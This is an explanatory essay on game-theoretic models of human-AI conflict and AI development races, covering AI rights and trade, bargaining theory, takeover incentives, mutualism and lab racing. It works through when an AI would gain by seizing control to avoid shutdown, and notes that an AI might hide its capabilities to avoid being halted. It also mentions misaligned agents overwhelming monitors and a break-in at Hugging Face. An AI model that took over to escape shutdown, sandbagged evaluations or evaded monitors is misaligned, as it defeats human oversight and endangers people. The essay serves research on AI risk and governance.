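Without a court, a single sale between a human and an AI is also a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets a payoff of 3 from an honest exchange, but a side that cheats an honest partner gets 5 and leaves the partner with 0. If the victim can sue, cheating yields only 2, so both sides keep the deal. The AI also needs property rights, because otherwise its owner could confiscate whatever it earned.

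Each trade earns a player 3, compared with 5,000 for a successful attack, but the players can trade repeatedly and can win a war only once. After 1,667 trades, each has earned 5,001, so attacking is no longer dominant.

The model leaves out discounting, and Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean more rounds. That is true only if the players are patient enough. If each values a payoff in the next round at a fraction δ of the same payoff now, trading forever is worth

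$$3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-\delta}$$

Endless trade is worth more than 5,000 only if the discount factor δ is above 0.9994. At 0.999, it is worth 3,000. If the players trade once a day, a δ of 0.9994 means they value a payoff a year away at about 80 per cent of the same payoff today.

The model also fixes an attacker's total at 5,000, however much it has already earned from trade. A real attacker might keep its earnings and add the spoils of war to them. It would then compare the spoils only with the trade still to come, so a long history of trade would not deter it.

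Even when trade is worth more than attack, each side still wants to attack if it expects the other to. The result is an assurance game. If trade is worth V in total and a player thinks the other will trade with probability q, it should trade when

$$q > \frac{1000}{V-4000}$$

A player must be 99.9 per cent sure that the other will cooperate when V is 5,001, but only 10 per cent sure when V is 14,000. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting the rights early, while humans could still exploit AI systems, because giving up that option would show that humans intend to cooperate.

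They also cite evidence that trade is associated with peace among people. In one experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. Such findings are weaker evidence about AI systems, which may one day need nothing from the people they trade with.

### The bargaining theory of war

The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why rational states fight, since war destroys some of what they are fighting over. Suppose humans and AI each have a 50 per cent chance of winning, and war destroys 20 per cent of all resources. Each side can then expect to get 40 per cent of the original resources by fighting. Both would prefer any peaceful split that gives each side more than 40 per cent, such as an equal split.

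One explanation for war is that the two sides disagree about who would win. If each thinks its own chance of winning is 65 per cent and would lose 10 per cent of the resources by fighting, each will demand at least 55 per cent, so no split can satisfy both.

In the 2025 interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Filan suggested that humans and AI systems might hold small contests, perhaps even games, to find out who would win a real war. Salib replied that uncertainty alone does not cause war, because two sides that agree that the odds are 60 to 40 can still settle on a split. He agreed that good evaluations of AI capabilities would help, provided both sides know the results.

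Fearon's other main explanation, which Robert Powell developed in 2006, is the commitment problem. Suppose an AI has a 0.2 chance of winning a war today but will have a 0.9 chance later, and each side loses 0.1 of the total if they fight. Humans can expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from fighting now. Later, the AI could expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from war, so it will not keep any bargain that leaves humans more than 0.2. If we ignore what happens before power shifts, humans do better by fighting now.

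Both sides lose by this. The AI can expect only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from a war today. If it could bind itself to leave humans 0.8 permanently, it would keep 0.2, and both sides would be better off than if they fought. In this simple model, war pays for the declining side whenever

$$p_{\text{later}} - p_{\text{now}} > c_H + c_A$$

where the left side is the rise in the AI's chance of winning, and the right side is the total cost of war to humans and the AI. Here the rise is 0.7 and the total cost is 0.2. A slower change in power, or a more destructive war, would make peace easier to keep.

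In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, Goldstein argues that commitment problems and information failures are unusually likely between humans and AI. Filan raised a similar problem with Salib. Because AI systems are easier to improve than people, both sides might foresee a time when AI could take everything. Humans would want to strike before that time, and the AI would want to strike before humans did.

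Salib agreed that a predictable future war would lead to war now, and said people should be "medium worried" about this. In his defence, he argued that strong parties often keep trading with weak ones. The United States could seize Guatemala's natural resources, for example, but finds it cheaper to buy coffee. The comparison supports his claim that strength alone does not lead to war, but it is less useful for the commitment problem, because Guatemala is not deciding whether to stop a rival from overtaking it.

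### The confrontation question

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, asks when an AI would gain by seizing control instead of accepting the risk of shutdown. The AI earns a reward of 1 at each step. While people remain in control, they shut it down with probability p at each step. It can end that risk by taking over, which costs it C and the reward for that step. It discounts later rewards at the rate γ, as the agents in the power-seeking theorems do. Its gain from taking over is

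$$\Delta = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)} - C$$

The first term is the value of an uninterrupted future that starts at the next step, and the second is the value of continuing under human control. When γ is 0.99 and p is 1 per cent, the two terms are 99 and 50.25. The AI therefore takes over if it would lose less than 48.75 steps of reward by doing so. The formula gives these limits for other values.

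| γ | Chance of shutdown per step | Takeover pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 8.0 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 48.75 |
| 0.99 | 10% | 89.8 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 50% | Never pays |

An AI that cares little about the future has little reason to attempt a takeover. If a takeover causes the AI no losses, it attacks only when its discount factor γ, the weight it gives to the future, is above 1/(1 + √p), where p is the chance of shutdown. For a 1 per cent chance, this threshold is about 0.91.

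Saklakov then lets humans respond. If Δ is zero or more, they cannot trust the AI to stay peaceful, so they try to shut it down first, and no peaceful equilibrium exists. If Δ is negative, peace can be an equilibrium. Saklakov keeps p fixed, but frightened people would be more likely to shut the AI down, which would raise p. As the table shows, raising p from 1 to 10 per cent nearly doubles what a patient AI would give up to take over, so precautions against an attack could lead the AI to attack.

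Saklakov also proves that an aligned AI never attacks, but this follows almost directly from the definition, because the model represents alignment as a value of C larger than anything the AI could gain. The result shows what developers need to achieve, but not how likely they are to succeed.

### If a first strike can fail

The AI in the confrontation model always succeeds when it tries to take over. If it instead succeeds with probability s, and people shut it down when it fails, the decision depends on s. With γ at 0.99, p at 1 per cent and C at 1, attacking is worth 99s − 1, compared with 50.25 for carrying on. The AI should therefore attack only if its chance of success is above about 52 per cent. When success was certain, the same AI gained 47.75 more by attacking than by carrying on.

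The same change matters in Salib and Goldstein's game. Suppose a successful surprise attack captures the full peacetime total of 6,000 and a failed one leaves the attacker with nothing. The attacker's payoff of 5,000 in the matrix then implies an 83 per cent chance of success. If the chance falls below 50 per cent, attacking a peaceful opponent is worth less than the 3,000 from ignoring it, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game even without trade.

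Imperfect defences can therefore deter an attack. Salib and Goldstein suggest an off switch that works only some of the time, or a system that would cripple production of advanced chips after a takeover. Losing those chips might hurt an AI far more than it would hurt people. But in the confrontation model, an off switch that people are likely to use in peacetime also raises p. The switch deters best if the AI expects people to use it only in response to an attack.

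### What humans could still sell

Trade prevents conflict only while each side has something to offer. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could still have something to offer even if AI becomes better than them at every task. They give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer should still hire the accountant, because doing the work herself would mean giving up $500 in legal fees.

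An AI that wants to find prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers so that it can use all its chips for mathematics. This works only if the AI is limited by something people can live without, such as advanced chips. If it is limited by energy, which people need to survive, the AI does better to take the power supply and let people starve.

Filan also said that wages could fall below what people need to live on, and that explaining a job to a person might take the AI more effort than doing it. Salib agreed that either could happen. His proposal makes sense only if it isn't obvious that trade will soon run out. In the meantime, he said, the law could make an AI's rights conditional on slower AI progress, which might help keep trade worthwhile.

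In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) asks whether a peaceful bargain would leave people better off than they were before AI. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if talks failed. If AI could take people's land and energy after talks failed, people might accept a deal that leaves them poorer than if AI had never existed.

Suppose the AI does not care about humans at all. It could produce a fraction θ of its full output without them, and they could destroy a fraction k of that output if bargaining failed. If humans need a share x of all resources to be as well off as before AI, they can get it only if

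$$(1-\theta) + k > x$$

The first term is the AI's dependence on people, and the second is the damage they can threaten. Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, so people need only a fifth of them. If the AI could produce 70 per cent of its output alone, its dependence would be 0.3, which is more than that fifth and leaves room for a deal that benefits both sides. If it could produce 90 per cent alone, its dependence would be only 0.1, and people would also have to be able to destroy more than 10 per cent of its output. That threat might preserve their standard of living, but the AI would do better without them.

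Comparative advantage guarantees only that people add something to the AI's output, and what they add may be worth less than the share they need. Threats against an AI also weaken as its output grows. Destroying 10 units is a 20 per cent loss to an AI that produces 50, but a 1 per cent loss to one that produces 1,000. An AI with most of the bargaining power can give people just enough to keep them working, even if it depends heavily on them.

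Once people have no leverage left, only the AI's concern for them can keep them as well off as before. In Mohseni's model, the AI gives weight α to human welfare and 1 − α to its own goal. Once it is fully independent, α has to be at least

$$\frac{\kappa x}{\kappa x + b}$$

where κ is how much the AI can produce from all resources and b is human welfare before AI. With x at 0.2 and b at 0.63, the minimum is 0.24 when κ is 1 and 0.97 when κ is 100. The numbers depend on the units for the two kinds of value. The direction depends on the AI always having a use for more resources, and on people's needs not shrinking as fast as its productivity grows.

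Mohseni cites a 2024 forum essay in which Matthew Barnett argues that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that people lose nothing if the AI can get everything it wants without touching what they have. But an AI with unlimited wants could outbid people for land, energy and materials without starting a war.

Salib and Goldstein also expect rights to fail once an AI has nothing to fear or gain from people. They think such an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful, while Mohseni assumes that AI systems will depend less on people as they become more capable. Neither analysis estimates how quickly that will happen. Researchers could look for evidence by measuring how much of the work of making chips, generating power and maintaining data centres still requires people.

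### Can an AI bind its future self?

Rights could make the commitment problem worse by letting an AI earn the money to become stronger. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI of moderate power might trade peacefully until it could win easily and then attack. They would therefore deny AI systems the rights to improve themselves, copy themselves without oversight or keep their activities private, and would impose heavy penalties for seeking dangerous power. Such penalties can deter an AI that owns property because it has something to lose.

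Penalties work only while someone can enforce them. Mohseni points out that a commitment device has to bind an AI that may later outthink its enforcers, and recommends building the device while people still have leverage. If the enforcer is another AI, people also have to trust that AI.

Humans in Mohseni's model can stop development instead of going to war. They will stop if they expect the later bargain to be worse for them than stopping, even if continuing could have made both sides better off. But they have to know how capable the AI is. If they would halt any highly capable AI, even an aligned one may hide its abilities if it values continuing. Halting development based on capability alone can therefore make the evaluations that Salib favours less informative.

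### Are there really two players?

Salib and Goldstein defend treating AI as one player by arguing that copies with the same goal could coordinate and that the first AGI might discourage investment in others. The break-in at Hugging Face is mixed evidence, because hundreds of agents coordinated but many others did not take part.

Having many AI systems would not necessarily protect people. Mohseni considers a population in which aligned systems leave 20 per cent of resources to humans and misaligned ones leave nothing. If systems that keep more resources spread faster, the misaligned ones gain ground unless penalties take at least 20 per cent of their resources on average. If monitors catch half of the misaligned systems and take half of what those systems have, the average loss is 25 per cent, which is enough at first. But if the monitors come from the same population, detection gets worse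 as the share of misaligned systems grows, and once that share exceeds a fifth, the misaligned systems take over.

Humanity is even less like a single player. A company that shuts down a misaligned AI gets most of the benefit, while everyone shares the risk of retaliation, so the company may provoke a conflict that humanity as a whole would prefer to avoid. Different groups may also compete to supply an AI with what it needs. Mohseni shows that if several identical groups can supply the same input, they bid the price down until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. But a small group that controls something irreplaceable could stay rich while everyone else loses out.

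Companies might also resist the rights that Salib and Goldstein propose. Filan pointed out that nobody will spend heavily on training an AI that can leave and work for itself. Salib suggested that such an AI could owe its developer a share of its revenue, perhaps 15 or 20 per cent, until investors had earned a capped return. He conceded that the game is very simple, with two players and no discounting, and that both assumptions will be false in the real world. He hopes that specialists in computational game theory will work out when the result holds without these assumptions.

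## The one-shot race between developers who trade safety for speed

AI companies also compete with each other, and a more careful company may lose to a less careful one. In the game of careful and fast developers, each company had only two options. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead lets each team choose how much safety to give up.

Each team in the model has a capability c, which is its ability to build AI, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). The teams choose once, at the same time. Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works safely with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

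A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a safe AI, where e is called enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

### How much safety a leader can afford

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of just under s − Δ. If it holds back, the leader wins and the laggard gets (1 − e)s. The laggard therefore holds back if

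$$(1-e)\,s \ \ge\ s-\Delta, \quad\text{or}\quad s \ \le\ \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

With a gap of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level no higher than 0.2 without giving the laggard a reason to overtake, so the race ends in disaster 80 per cent of the time. If the leader chose 0.6, the laggard would get a payoff of 0.3 by holding back and almost 0.5 by overtaking. If enmity is 0.1 instead, the limit rises to 1 and the leader can take every precaution.

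The leader cannot improve matters by being more careful alone. When enmity is 0.5, the laggard's equilibrium safety level is 0.1, just low enough to tie with the leader. If the leader took any more care, the laggard would win, and the leader's expected payoff would fall from 0.2 to 0.05. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

### Why knowing more can raise the risk

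Teams may not know their rivals' capability, or even their own. Armstrong and colleagues model this by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, capability affects who wins more than corner-cutting does. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2 and enmity is 1.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
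| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Two teams that know nothing have no reason to reduce safety here. If one team lowers its safety from 1 by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/2. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster, so the overall risk also rises by ε/2 and cancels the gain.

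A team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of half that capability. Weak teams therefore take the largest risks, but a weak team wins only if its rival is even weaker. When both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends instead on the gap between the two teams. If their capabilities are 1.9 and 1.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.95 when it knows only its own capability, but 0.1 when both are public.

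Public information can also make a race safer. When two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 0.3, public information raises the leader's safety from 0.75 to 1. Whether it raises or lowers the overall risk depends on the model's parameters. If enmity is 0.5 and µ is 1.5, the chance of disaster is 33 per cent when teams know only their own capabilities and 30 per cent when they know everyone's.

The danger of public information also depends on the assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. If two developers' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

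$$\frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1}+e^{mk_2}}$$

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures how decisive the race is. A developer with a lead of 0.1 wins about 52 per cent of the time if m is 1, and more than 99 per cent of the time if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is riskier than private information only in highly decisive races. In other races, the benefit when developers learn they are far apart outweighs the harm when they learn they are close. Albert Einstein, for example, later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

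Whether developers should reveal their capabilities therefore depends partly on how predictable AI progress is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when the new technology improves on an existing one and less decisive when researchers have to search widely for an idea that works.

They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The more the loser's precautions matter compared with the winner's, the more dangerous the race becomes. Safety is then partly a public good, so each developer benefits from the other's precautions and has less reason to take its own.

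### Does another developer make the race riskier?

In the table above, five teams are more dangerous than two, whatever they know about capability. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. If µ is 10 and enmity is 1, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent, because the most capable of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

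*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total, each spends a larger fraction of its resources on speed. Suppose a single firm with 100 units would spend 50 on speed, while each of four firms with 25 units would spend 20. Splitting the firm into four would raise total spending on speed from 50 to 80 and leave each new firm with only 5 units for safety. AGI would arrive sooner and be more likely to cause a catastrophe.

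When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part. For example, if winning safely is worth 10 to a firm, every firm loses 10 in a disaster, and AGI has a 60 per cent chance of causing one, then building AGI first is worth 4 − 6 = −2. But if a rival will build it anyway, staying out is worth −6, so the firm joins the race. This could help explain why some company leaders warn about AI while investing billions in it, and why they might welcome rules that bind everyone.

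The same critical number of firms determines whether limits on computing power help. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below that number, it also makes AGI safer, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety, but above it, AGI becomes more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that merging firms or adding a cautious public project improves welfare in some cases.

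An earlier model by one of them reached a different conclusion about the number of players. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who each decide how far to loosen the restrictions on their technology. Looser restrictions make a player's technology more competitive, but the risk of catastrophe depends only on the loosest restrictions any player chooses. A player who is more careful than the most reckless one lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, all players are equally reckless, and the player who most values winning determines how reckless they can be.

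A race between two players is more dangerous than having only one, but adding more players reduces recklessness. With N players, the gain from loosening restrictions slightly is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two players and 0.09 for ten, because a small improvement is less likely to change who wins when there are more players. If the prize is small compared with the harm of a catastrophe, the danger is greatest with two players.

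In the 2026 model, developers draw on a common stock of resources, so each new firm leaves less for the others, whereas Polborn's model has no common stock. The 2026 model is more relevant if developers compete for a limited supply of chips and researchers. A regulator deciding whether to allow a merger would need to know how much they do.

### Shared prizes and cheaper safety

Competition for the prize is one reason to race. Another is that each developer bears only part of the risk its speed creates. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure the effect of each separately. In Gan's model, three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The model runs from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

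In the main scenario, racing labs take 18 months and have a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 per cent. More than 90 per cent of this difference in risk disappears if Gan removes the competition for the prize first, but the competition accounts for less of it if he removes the shared risk first. Averaged over both orders, the competition's share of the difference is 65 per cent, or 44 per cent in a scenario where racing has a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe.

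These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from another group's scenario, then chose a strength of competition that would make racing labs move at that speed.

How the prize is divided matters because most race models give it all to one winner. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, sharing the benefits would raise the loser's payoff, which is the same as lowering enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* studies a pledge by developers to donate much of any extremely large profits they make. Firms gain from joining under a wide range of conditions, and they join more often when the race is more dangerous. But sharing is not enough to prevent recklessness if small leads still earn much larger shares. In Polborn's model, whether one player wins everything or the prize is divided, players become extremely reckless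 when the outcome is sensitive enough to who is ahead.

No lab could get ahead under an ideal form of open source, in which every lab immediately publishes what it learns about capabilities. Gan calculates that labs would then slow to the speed of the common rule. Actual releases are late and incomplete, and foreign rivals can use them too.

Most of these models also assume that safety slows development. Suppose that in the two-team race, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by only half a unit. With a gap of 0.1, the laggard now has to set its safety 0.2 below the leader's to win. The leader can therefore set its own safety at 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, twice as high as before. If safety did not slow development at all, the leader could take every precaution. Research that makes precautions cheaper or quicker could therefore reduce risk even if developers remained just as hostile to each other.

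Requiring more safety work may do less than limiting speed. In Gan's main scenario, making every lab spend a quarter of its computing power on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 per cent, while the common rule lowers it to 4 per cent. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed. Gan expects labs to race as fast as before under the accord, because each still gains as much by speeding up.

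One developer could also slow down alone. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that credibly commits to more safety can lead its rivals to slow down too, which may benefit everyone. Gan finds that rivals only partly match the slowdown, so one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to all labs.

In all of these models, developers choose a speed or a level of safety only once. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach the dangerous equilibrium gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the others. Developers who can keep watching each other might also slow down together, which a one-shot model cannot represent.

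### How people race

Fernández Domingos and Han ran their race experiment between June 2024 and July 2025. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each player took the role of a company and could see the rival's past choices and progress. In each round, players chose Safe or Unsafe, and Unsafe moved them half a step further. A race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine.

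The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. Each player also earned between 0.6 and 2.4 points per round. A winner could suffer a setback that wiped out all their points, but losers could not. The risk for a winner who had always chosen Unsafe was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, and a winner who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk.

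If players had to pick one action for the whole race, their expected points would be as follows, where p is the maximum risk.

| | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe | 121.6 × (1 − p) | 68 × (1 − p) |

It is an equilibrium for both players to choose Safe if 59 is at least 121.6 × (1 − p), so p must be at least about 0.515. It is an equilibrium for both to choose Unsafe if 68 × (1 − p) is at least 5.4, so p must be at most about 0.921. Between these thresholds, both outcomes are equilibria and the race is an assurance game. The groups with maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent were in this range, while the 10 per cent group was below it.

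Players still had much more reason to be careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. In this simplified game, a player in the 60 per cent group should choose Safe only if they are at least 68 per cent sure that their rival will too. In the 90 per cent group, they need to be only 3 per cent sure. But players responded to risk much less than this calculation would suggest. They chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time in both groups, compared with 64 per cent in the 10 per cent group.

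Real players could switch between Safe and Unsafe during the race, which makes unconditional caution easy to exploit. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90 per cent, and one player always chooses Safe. A rival who chooses Unsafe once and Safe eight times wins by half a step, with only a 10 per cent risk of a setback. That is worth about 99 points to the rival, compared with 59 if the rival also always chose Safe.

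Fernández Domingos and Han therefore added strategies that copy the rival's last move. With these strategies available, always playing Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. At 90 per cent risk, the only equilibrium is for both players to start with Safe and then copy each other. At 10 and 60 per cent, both players choose Unsafe throughout.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant, and not significant when the researchers left players' first-round choices out of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

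The evidence that people match their rivals is stronger. In a simpler version of the analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe more than doubled after the rival had chosen it. Both findings came from analyses not planned in advance, and neither establishes cause and effect.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, finds that some laggards avoid risky technology until they catch up. A laggard does this if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable.

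### How language models race

In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse* reported on seven language models playing the same game against copies of themselves. The models differed greatly in how often they chose Unsafe during the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

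GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average, but an average can hide differences in how players behave. The researchers sorted the races into 11 common patterns of play, and people used all of them. All of Claude Opus 5's races fell into two patterns, each of which began with both players choosing Safe. About half of GPT-5.4-nano's races fit none of the patterns.

The rival's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do next. The gap in progress best predicted GPT-5-nano's next move, and the maximum risk best predicted the next moves of two of the Gemini models.

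In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading. When one sentence in the prompt described its company's executive as willing to take large risks, it instead chose Unsafe less often when last (50 per cent) than when leading (63 per cent). Adding players did not consistently make the models more or less careful.

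A model can also make a valid move without understanding the game. When the researchers tested an eighth, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. The other seven models may not have this problem, but researchers would have to rule it out before treating their choices as strategy.

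### From players to companies

Neither group of players faced the stakes that AI developers face. The people played for a bonus of at most £5, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster caused by one reckless team hurts everyone, including careful rivals. An experiment in which a setback hurt every player would test that model more directly. People might be more careful if their choices could hurt others, or less careful if they expected a rival to cause the disaster anyway.

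Companies also have reputations to protect, and regulators and staff who may object to cutting corners. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge most of these differences. Their experiment shows that people may match a rival's risky choices even for small sums. This makes it plausible that companies do the same, but does not show how often. Researchers could look for more direct evidence in companies' records, for example by checking whether safety testing gets shorter after a rival releases a stronger model.

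## The pacing game between developers who can watch each other

In the one-shot race, developers choose a speed before they see what their rivals do. Real companies can watch each other and change speed at any time, and in July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies asked for a way to slow down together. In an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, because each company is under pressure "not to unilaterally slow". By September, 1,386 employees had signed. Fortune (2026) reported that the signers included senior researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

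In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a group of agents as misaligned as those that broke into Hugging Face, but more capable, could cause a catastrophe. He proposed first giving outside evaluators employee-like access to each company, then limiting the speed of development within democratic countries, and finally coordinating with authoritarian governments. The heads of several rival companies soon backed him. In November, he outlined legislation that would include speed limits, but he rejected a general pause (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

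Critics questioned who would benefit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to letting the industry police itself and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race. Others warned that government intervention could protect the profits of established companies.

Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations writes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the rival AI companies seem to see a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither will slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models when companies that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without government intervention. They find that this depends largely on how dangerous racing is.

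### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Two firms each choose a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability grows at its chosen speed, and the more capable firm sets the frontier. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. If g is 0.5, a firm that starts at the threshold and races for two units of time ends 1 unit above it.

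There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard rate, the chance of disaster per unit of time if none has happened yet. The hazard rate may rise with the distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, firm i earns profit at the rate

$$e^{\alpha A_i - \beta A_j}$$

where $A_i$ is its own capability, $A_j$ is its rival's, α is the gain from its own progress and β is the loss from its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

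If both firms start at the threshold, they can pace, which means moving along it at speed g without risk. Their profits then grow at the rate g(α − β). If they both race, profits grow faster, at the rate α − β, but the hazard may keep rising as they leave the threshold behind. Fudenberg and Koh summarise this changing hazard with a single number, the effective hazard λ. It is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same amount. Per unit of initial profit, the two paths are worth

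$$\text{pacing: } \frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)} \qquad\qquad \text{racing: } \frac{1}{r-(\alpha-\beta)+\lambda}$$

where r is the rate at which the firms discount future profit. Suppose α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5 and r is 3. Pacing is then worth 1/2.5 = 0.4. With an effective hazard of 0.9, racing is worth 1/2.9, or about 0.345.

### When a firm will slow down

Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs for the effective hazard.

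| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing, with no lasting pacing |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not constant racing |

The lower cutoff is the extra growth in profits the firms get from racing together instead of pacing together. If the hazard is smaller than this cutoff, both firms prefer the race. With a hazard of 0.4, for example, racing is worth 1/2.4, or about 0.417, compared with 0.4 for pacing. The firms get the outcome they want, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma. Any conflict is between the firms and everyone else whom a disaster would harm.

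The upper cutoff concerns a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing. If the two are level, slowing down makes the firm no safer, because its rival still pushes the frontier forward. A leader at the threshold can avoid the hazard by slowing to speed g, but only until its rival catches up. In the meantime, it gives up (1 − g)α of growth in its profits. If the hazard is larger than that, the leader gains from a short slowdown even if its rival never slows.

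Between the cutoffs, the firms are in an assurance game. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the hazard is 0.9 and the leader is at the threshold, 0.1 ahead of its rival. If the leader slows to 0.5 and the rival races, the rival catches up in 0.2 units of time. The leader's profits stay level during this period because its own progress adds as much as its rival's takes away. The period is worth 0.150 to the leader, and discounting reduces the value of whatever follows to 55 per cent.

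If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to race too, and slowing down is worth 0.150 + 0.549 × 0.345, or 0.3396, to the leader. Racing from the start is worth 0.3448, so the leader loses by slowing down. But if the rival starts pacing once it has caught up, slowing down is worth 0.150 + 0.549 × 0.4, or about 0.370. So the leader should slow down if it thinks there is at least a 17 per cent chance that its rival will join it.

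In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a firm that slows down gives up its lead. The follower races until the two are level, and both pace only after that. This counts against the suspicion that a leader would call for pacing only to stay ahead, but it also conflicts with Amodei's hope that companies could pace "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

Pacing is also harder to start late. Firms that are already above the threshold have to pause until safety catches up, and their existing systems remain dangerous while they wait. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two firms level with each other in the example would do better to race than to pause if they were more than about 0.06 above the threshold.

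### Why faster safety research may not end the race

Faster safety progress favours pacing because it reduces what a firm gains by racing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs in the example fall from 0.5 to 0.1 and from 1 to 0.2. If the hazard jumps to 0.9 as soon as the frontier passes the threshold and then stays there, constant racing stops being an equilibrium once g is above 0.55.

The result changes if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance from the threshold. Faster safety progress then also keeps racing firms closer to the threshold, which makes the race less dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh show that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. In the example, if each unit of distance adds 3 to the hazard, racing is an equilibrium at every g below 1.

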